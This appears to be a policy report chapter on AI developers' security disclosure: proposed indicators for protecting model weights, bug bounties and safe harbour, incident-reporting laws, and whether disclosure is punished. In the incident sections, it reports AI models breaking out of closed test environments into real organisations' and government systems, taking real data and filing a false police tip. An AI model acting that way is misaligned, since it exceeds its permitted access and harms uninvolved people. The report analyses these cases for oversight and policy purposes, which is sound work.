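### Seven proposed indicators

The seven indicators below are a new proposal and don't come from any existing index. They cover all weights that a developer keeps private, including those of unreleased models. A developer earns the point for a clear answer, even an unflattering one.

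| Indicator | What earns the point | What a reader learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Attackers** | The kinds of attacker the controls should stop now, and the kinds they probably wouldn't | What the developer has promised | Whether the developer expects to stop him |
| **2. Controls** | Each class of control now protecting the weights, and a date by which it was working | Which kinds of attack the developer has prepared for | Which defences to expect, and perhaps a neglected area |
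| **3. Coverage** | The share of systems holding weights that have all the main controls: under half, half to 90%, over 90% but not all, or all | Whether the controls are widespread | Whether gaps exist, but not where |
| **4. Outside testing** | The date of the last attempt by outsiders to reach the weights, the effort in person-weeks, the access they started with, and the methods they couldn't use | How hard somebody tried | Which methods the testers didn't try |
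| **5. Exceptions** | How many systems are exempt from a main control (none, 1–9, 10–99, or 100 or more), and the main kinds of reason | Whether staff follow the rules in practice | That exemptions exist, and roughly why |
| **6. Suppliers** | Whether the same controls apply on suppliers' machines, and whether the attackers in indicator 1 include suppliers' own staff | Whether the promise holds in other companies' data centres | Whether a supplier might be an easier target |
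| **7. Changes** | What the developer has added, removed or weakened since its last report, or a statement that nothing has changed | Whether security is improving | What is new and may still have flaws |

Developers can disclose the first indicator with little risk, because an admission like Anthropic's about the most capable states doesn't show anyone how to reach the weights. Disclosing the sixth would resolve the question about cloud partners that Anthropic's critic and staff couldn't settle.

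Bands make the coverage question safer to answer. In the earlier example of a developer with 40 computing clusters, two of which lacked a limit on outgoing data, the answer would be "over 90% but not all". An attacker who knew the total could work out that between one and three clusters lacked the limit, but not which ones. A customer would learn that nearly all the clusters had the limit.

The question about exceptions is the riskiest to answer. The developer should give broad reasons for them, such as "old equipment" or "research needs", and shouldn't name the missing control. If even a band would identify a particular system, the developer should give the answer to its regulator and say publicly that it has done so. That public statement wouldn't earn the point, but the scorer should record it separately from no answer.

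A developer can usefully describe its security changes without helping attackers much. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported that it had immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for tasks that could run code or use tools with internet access. It said it had then restored more limited access and reviewed each kind of work separately. OpenAI thus explained what had changed and why, while revealing little to attackers beyond the fact that access was now more limited. A developer that installs a completely new system should have staff test it before announcing it.

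The developer also has to check the seven answers together. Suppose it reports that its coverage has fallen from "all" to "over 90% but not all" and announces a new cloud supplier in the same report. An attacker could reasonably guess that the gap is at the new supplier. The developer could avoid this by extending coverage to the supplier before moving any weights there, which would also be more secure.

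Two people should score each answer independently and copy out the sentence that earned the point. That sentence must describe what the developer does now, and if it is more than a year old, the developer must confirm that it is still true. It must also be specific enough that someone with full access to the company could prove it false. "Two people must approve access to the weights" passes this test, but "we take a rigorous approach to access" doesn't.

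### Rescoring the two answers

The table shows how the documents behind the two answers, and the June 2024 post that OpenAI could have cited, score on the new indicators. The scores leave out the one-year limit, which would have required OpenAI to confirm that both posts were still accurate.

| Indicator | Anthropic's ASL-3 report | OpenAI's May 2024 post | OpenAI's June 2024 post |
|---|---|---|---|
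| 1. Attackers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Controls | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Outside testing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Suppliers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **0** | **1** |

Anthropic earns the first point because its report follows a published standard that lists which attackers it aims to stop and which it excludes. It earns the second because it described working controls in a dated report, although it didn't say when each one started. The point for changes is a little generous. Anthropic explained what it had added to its previous standard, but the news that it had narrowed its promise about insiders appeared in a different document.

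Anthropic narrowly misses other points. It admitted exceptions but didn't say how many there were or what kinds of reasons it had for them, and it didn't say how much effort its testers had put in. It also left unclear whether the attackers it promised to stop included cloud partners' staff. Another scorer might still give it the suppliers point for requiring equivalent controls from those partners, which would bring its total to four.

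In May 2024 OpenAI wrote about "sophisticated cyber threat actors" but did not say which ones its controls could stop. It also wrote that unauthorised cloud engineers must not be able to reach the weights, but did not say whether they could at the time. Its June post earns a point for the approvals, the expiring permissions and the limits on outgoing data. In the same post, OpenAI said that it sometimes allows exceptions, with other controls to compensate, and that an outside company had tested its research systems. Like Anthropic, it gave too little detail about the exceptions or the testing to earn a point for either.

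Both companies score 1 on the current indicator. The new set of indicators distinguishes a detailed account of working controls from a list of proposals, and shows each company what is missing from its disclosure. Anthropic could probably earn the four points it lacks by publishing a paragraph of new information.

### How a company could defeat the indicators

Companies already publish many security claims that would be hard to prove false. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* lists "advanced access controls, comprehensive security monitoring, cryptographic protections, and defense in depth". In a document about its OpenAI for Countries programme, the company says it makes sure that access is "tightly controlled and rigorously enforced". A lenient scorer might accept the first claim under the present theft indicator, since encryption and monitoring resemble the examples in its notes. Neither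 claim would earn a point under the new rules, because no test could show, for example, that access controls weren't "advanced".

Specific answers can be empty too. Imagine a company that gives these answers:

1. Its controls should stop amateurs and nobody else.
2. Staff have needed a password to reach the weights since January 2025.
3. All its systems require the password.
4. Two outsiders spent one week in March trying to guess passwords over the internet, starting with no access. They weren't allowed to try anything else.
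5. No system is exempt.
6. Suppliers' machines require the password too, but suppliers' staff aren't among the attackers it expects to stop.
7. Nothing has changed since last year.

This company would score seven out of seven, more than twice Anthropic's total, even though a competent criminal could easily defeat its security. So nobody should use the total to rank companies by security. An index should print the companies' answers side by side, so a customer can see that one company prepares for amateurs and another for criminal gangs. It could also have an expert compare each set of answers with RAND's levels, and publish that judgement separately from the points.

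Box-ticking can also change what companies do. If an index counts classes of control, a security team may buy a cheap product in each class instead of fixing the weakness that worries it most. If companies receive a sample answer, many will copy its structure and perhaps its wording. Publishing several samples would help, including some that score 0, with the reasons for their scores.

Other tricks are harder to spot. A developer could report full coverage by leaving backups or research machines out of the count. It could describe a thousand exempt servers as one system, which would move it from the highest band of exceptions to the second lowest. It could report many person-weeks of testing by people with no experience of attacking data centres. The rules can require the developer to count every machine that holds a copy of the weights. A scorer working from public documents can't check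 that count, though an auditor with access to the developer's inventory and network could.

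## Reporting incidents and receiving reports of weaknesses

Even a developer with good security controls will sometimes learn of a weakness from someone outside the company, or have an incident that other people need to know about. A developer will handle both better if it has decided in advance how to respond.

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that anyone on the internet could read a DeepSeek database containing users' chats and secret keys. WIRED reported that the researchers weren't sure how to tell DeepSeek, so they wrote to every company email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. DeepSeek closed off the database within half an hour but hadn't replied when WIRED published its story. If the researchers had given up, the database might have stayed open to anyone who wanted to copy it.

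### Bounties, disclosure policies and safe harbour

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A coordinated disclosure policy sets out where to send a report privately and how long to wait before publishing it. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. A researcher may need all three, because a reward is little use to someone who fears being sued for testing the system.

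The 2025 Transparency Index has a question about each of these, and two more about how developers report incidents. Stanford CRFM published OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers with their scores:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run a public bug bounty that covers the model? | 1 | 0 |
| Does it define a process for outsiders to report flaws in the model? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it disclose its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers? | 1 | 1 |
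| Does it disclose how it handles and reports major security incidents? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it disclose how it handles and reports misuse of the model? | 0 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues grouped these five questions with one about user feedback and one about working with governments. IBM earned all seven points, Writer six, AI21 Labs and OpenAI five each, Amazon and Anthropic four each, Google and Mistral three each, and Meta two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. A company could have earned the first three points in the table by saying it had no bounty, process or safe harbour, so those four hadn't disclosed even that.

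The bounty scores are misleading. OpenAI told the Index that it paid between $200 and $20,000 for flaws in ChatGPT, its developer interface and other services. Its programme excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what the model writes. Anthropic's programme paid people to find ways around the safeguards that prevent misuse of its models. That fits the question's wording, a bounty "under which the model is in scope", better than OpenAI's programme does. But the scorers gave Anthropic a 0 because it hadn't published the terms.

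OpenAI's figure was also out of date. In March 2025 the company had announced in *Security on the path to AGI* that it was raising its top reward for exceptional findings to $100,000. Later that year it offered selected testers $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards against biological misuse on a whole set of questions. Anthropic had offered up to $25,000 for a similar jailbreak in May 2025. By the end of 2025, both companies would pay for at least some jailbreaks, but only from people they had selected.

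Even a $100,000 bounty is tiny compared with the value of a stolen frontier model, so it won't match what a thief would pay for a weakness. Bounties mainly attract people who were never going to sell to a thief, but they give those people a reason to spend their time on one company's systems rather than another's.

More seriously, OpenAI's disclosure policy requires anyone who reports a flaw to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, and its answer to the Index gives no deadline for authorising it. The Index's sample answer sets a limit of 45 days. Publicity seems to have hurried software vendors into fixing flaws, so a policy with no time limit takes away the finder's main way to press for a fix. The scorer noted that publication needed OpenAI's approval but still awarded the point.

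Researchers who want to study jailbreaks can't rely on either Anthropic's or OpenAI's safe harbour. According to Stanford CRFM, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who, in its "sole determination", acted in good faith. This promise excludes tests of the model and its outputs. OpenAI protects people who follow its bounty rules, but the scorer found it unclear whether this covers problems with the model itself. According to the Index's notes, a safe harbour should cover AI flaws and shouldn't depend on the company's discretion. Both companies still earned the point because the scoring rule also gives credit for clearly describing incomplete protection. Neither safe harbour includes a promise not to close the researcher's account.

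### Reporting a flaw in a model

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three changes to help outsiders report flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, not only security holes, and protect the people who report them. A shared coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it concerned. Two leaders of the Transparency Index, Klyman and Bommasani, co-wrote the paper, so the Index partly scores companies on whether they follow its own team's advice.

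The standard form would make it easier to tell when two reports describe the same flaw in a language model. In ordinary software, a public catalogue called CVE gives each known flaw a number, so vendors, customers and researchers know when they are discussing the same one. Flaws in language models are harder to tell apart. Two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness, and a jailbreak that fails after an update may work again in another language.

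A model's name may not identify which version has a reported flaw. OpenAI's name "o3" always refers to the latest release of that model, while a dated name such as "gpt-4-0613" refers to a version that never changes. If a researcher reports a flaw in "o3", an engineer who reads the report a month later may be testing a different version.

A model can also answer the same request differently each time. If a prompt produces a forbidden answer 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong and closing the report. After a supposed fix, the engineer would need about 60 clean attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 5%. A useful report therefore has to include the exact model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded.

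The coordinating body matters because some flaws affect several companies. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five developers' models has to contact all five and follow five sets of rules. If one developer then publishes the flaw, it exposes the other four. CERT has coordinated the handling of software flaws for decades, and the same approach would probably work for AI if developers agreed to take part.

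A waiting period before publication is harder to carry over from software to models. Forty-five days makes sense if the vendor will have a patch by then, but a flaw in a model may have no reliable fix. Waiting longer may then achieve nothing, and publishing the working prompt may help many attackers before anyone has a fix. The best compromise is probably for the researcher to publish the type of flaw, the models affected and how often the attack works, and to share the exact wording only with developers and with researchers working on defences.

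Developers reasonably worry that a broad programme would bring thousands of trivial complaints about bad answers, and that people caught misusing a model would claim to be researchers. The rules of conduct help with both. A developer can require evidence that the flaw is repeatable, and can limit protection to people who report promptly, take no more data than they need to demonstrate the flaw, and don't use it to harm anyone. Someone who reports a jailbreak only after losing their account would not be protected.

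### What developers must report

The law partly determines what a developer must report about its own incidents. All the rules in the table already apply except New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. The EU code binds only its signatories.

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
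| **New York, RAISE as amended** | Much the same list | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from the office |
| **EU code of practice** | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days for infrastructure, five for breaches, ten for deaths, 15 for other harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
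| **US securities law** | A cybersecurity incident that a reasonable investor would consider important | Four business days after the company decides that it meets this test | Investors, through a public filing | The incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company |
| **US federal requirement of October 2026** | Security incidents involving a company's models | None reported | The affected parties | Nothing reported |

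California, home to most of the leading American developers, requires them to report the theft of their weights only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied Claude's weights and nobody came to harm, Anthropic would not have to report the theft to California, but under the EU code it would have five days to tell the AI Office. California could therefore be among the last to hear about the kind of theft that RAND's security levels were designed to prevent.

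The gap exists because lawmakers wanted reports about catastrophes, not about every intrusion. But a stolen model is dangerous because of what the thief may do with it later. If a regulator hears about the theft only after someone is hurt, the warning comes too late to help.

Under each of the first four rules, the reporting period begins only when the developer learns of the incident or reaches a conclusion about it. A company that rarely reads its logs can take months to notice an incident and still meet every deadline. The securities rule is meant to limit this by requiring companies to decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is important. It also lets the Attorney General postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

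The federal requirement is the newest and vaguest. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports that officials announced it on 9 October 2026, the same day that Anthropic published an account of its models' misbehaviour on outside websites. Companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents that involve their models. This is the only one of the five rules that requires companies to notify the people affected directly, since the others send the report to officials or investors, who might pass it on.

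### Four cases compared

| Case | When it began | When the developer knew | When others heard privately | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum** | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff and board, April 2023 | July 2024, from The New York Times |
| **DeepSeek's open database** | By January 2025 | January 2025, from Wiz | – | January 2025, from Wiz |
| **Claude's break-ins during hacking tests** | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 30 July 2026, from Anthropic |
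| **Claude's false police tip** | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 9 October 2026, from Anthropic and the police |

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had taken details of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board about the breach but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

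Customers had little to protect themselves from, so the first reason has some force. The second is much weaker, because a company can easily be wrong about who is behind an intrusion, and the FBI is better placed to check. The intruder took know-how, which can stay useful longer than stolen weights. California's list of incidents still doesn't include theft of know-how.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that staff started reviewing records of past tests on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had found that Claude models, which were supposed to be working in closed simulations, had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the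 worst case, a model obtained several hundred rows of real data from a database.

Anthropic told the organisations three days after finding the incidents and the public three days after that. It reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. They learned of the break-ins only because OpenAI had published a report of its own incident, which prompted Anthropic to look for similar ones. This is one of the clearest benefits any incident report in this field has produced. A confidential report from OpenAI to a regulator might have had the same effect, but only if the regulator had quickly warned the other developers.

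Anthropic's first report was incomplete because its review of 141,006 test runs had missed a separate batch. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a further break-in, in January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September. The affected organisation's systems had been at risk for about eight months before anyone outside Anthropic could read about the break-in.

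On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it.

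Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, as Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident and another nine to tell the police. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the nine days. To shorten the 72, Anthropic would have had to monitor its models as they acted, or forbid them to send forms at all. It has since ended the testing process involved and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

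The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's October report. Others involved federal, state and local government websites, where models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they shouldn't have, or got round limits on access to public data. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency, but left the outside organisations' names out of the report because some of them asked it to. That seems fair to the victims, who had done nothing to cause the incidents and might attract other attackers if their sites' flaws were known. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the effects were minimal. Philadelphia could publicly dispute Anthropic's account only because the city had chosen to identify itself.

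None of these 2026 cases fits the Transparency Index's definitions. The Index counts an event as a security incident if outsiders attack the model or service, and as misuse if somebody uses the model to do harm. A model breaking into a stranger's system during its developer's own test fits neither definition. California's act would probably not cover the cases either, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the billion dollars the act treats as catastrophic.

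### Writing an incident report

Anthropic's July report is a good model in one respect. It gives the dates when staff began looking, found the incidents and told the victims, and the month of the earliest of the three cases. Readers can therefore tell slow detection from slow reporting, a distinction needed in the Philadelphia case. OpenAI's answer to the Index is less useful. OpenAI promises a full analysis of the cause within five business days of recovery, but the evidence it cites is a note about one incident in June 2025, not a standing policy.

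A report should also say what the developer searched and what it left out. Anthropic wrote, "We reviewed 141,006 runs," but did not say how many runs its records contained or how it chose which ones to review. With those details, readers could have judged the statement more easily and guessed that more cases might turn up.

A developer should tell the victims of an incident first, because they may still have an intruder's software on their machines or passwords to change. If the incident involved a flaw in another company's product, the developer should tell that company at the same time. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, so OpenAI had a vulnerability to report, as an outside researcher would. The public report can wait a few days until the victims have acted, and it can leave out how the intrusion worked, but it shouldn't wait until the developer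 understands everything. Anthropic published within a week of finding its incidents and said it would correct the details later.

### Whether disclosure brings punishment

In its 2025 response to the Index, Anthropic said it did not promise to publish security incidents because doing so would show attackers its weak points and force its security managers to spend their time reassuring frantic customers. Companies also fear lawsuits and regulators, and the events of late 2026 gave them some reason for that fear.

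In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible breaches of consumer protection law. The FTC had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate the same two companies, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has also sued OpenAI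 over the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the suit was "completely without merit".

The two companies that published the most about their models' misbehaviour are also the two under investigation. A developer with similar incidents in its records could easily conclude that it should keep quiet about them or stop looking for more. Not looking would be worse, because nobody would then warn the victims.

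The inquiries are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they first appear. The FTC began its investigation in the summer, so Anthropic's October report can't have caused it, although the July disclosures may have. Anthropic told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Hugging Face had already announced its break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so an investigation would probably have followed anyway. The FTC was still gathering testimony in late October, and the European Commission had not formally opened its case by early December. Some lawyers argue that the EU's research exemption covers the tests. It is too early to say that either company has been penalized at all, let alone for being open.

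The complaints are also mostly about conduct and delay. Philadelphia's police objected that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate and that it had taken too long, but they didn't object to being told. If Anthropic had said nothing, the tip would have stayed in a spam folder and the company would have avoided the criticism. Honesty hurt Anthropic, but the harm amounted to a few days of bad press.

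Concealing a breach can cost a company much more if the breach later becomes public. In 2016, hackers took data about 57 million of Uber's customers and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and kept the theft quiet for a year. After new managers disclosed it, Uber paid US states $148 million to settle their claims. In 2022, a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing an FTC investigation. The case also shows that a company can use bounties to buy silence as well as to find flaws.

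OpenAI suffered less. The intrusion into its forum stayed out of the news for more than a year, and the main consequence was an embarrassing article that also reported an employee's warning to the board about foreign theft. No law clearly required disclosure, and nobody had lost personal data. A company that looked only at this case might reasonably conclude that silence had done OpenAI less harm than disclosure would have.

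The chance that a concealed incident is exposed depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 employees know and each has a 0.2% chance a year of telling a journalist or a regulator. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 55%. Concealment then does the company less expected harm than immediate disclosure only if exposure would be less than about 1.8 times as harmful as disclosure. If only ten people know, the chance is about 2%, and exposure would have to be about 50 times as harmful as disclosure before concealment became the worse choice. Laws that protect employees who report violations, like California's, raise each employee's chance of reporting and so change the calculation most for small groups.

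Public cases probably make concealment look riskier than it is, because nobody can study the cases that stayed secret. The argument that secrets always come out is therefore a poor basis for policy. A regulator has to make disclosure the better choice for a company that expects to keep its secret.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots and removed the pilots' names. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system works partly because there are so many pilots that an unnamed report could have come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train the strongest models, so a report that one of these models had broken into an AI hosting company would identify its developer at once. A regulator could still promise smaller fines to developers that report incidents quickly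 and larger ones to those that hide them. Neither the FTC nor the European Commission has yet shown how much credit it will give Anthropic and OpenAI for coming forward.
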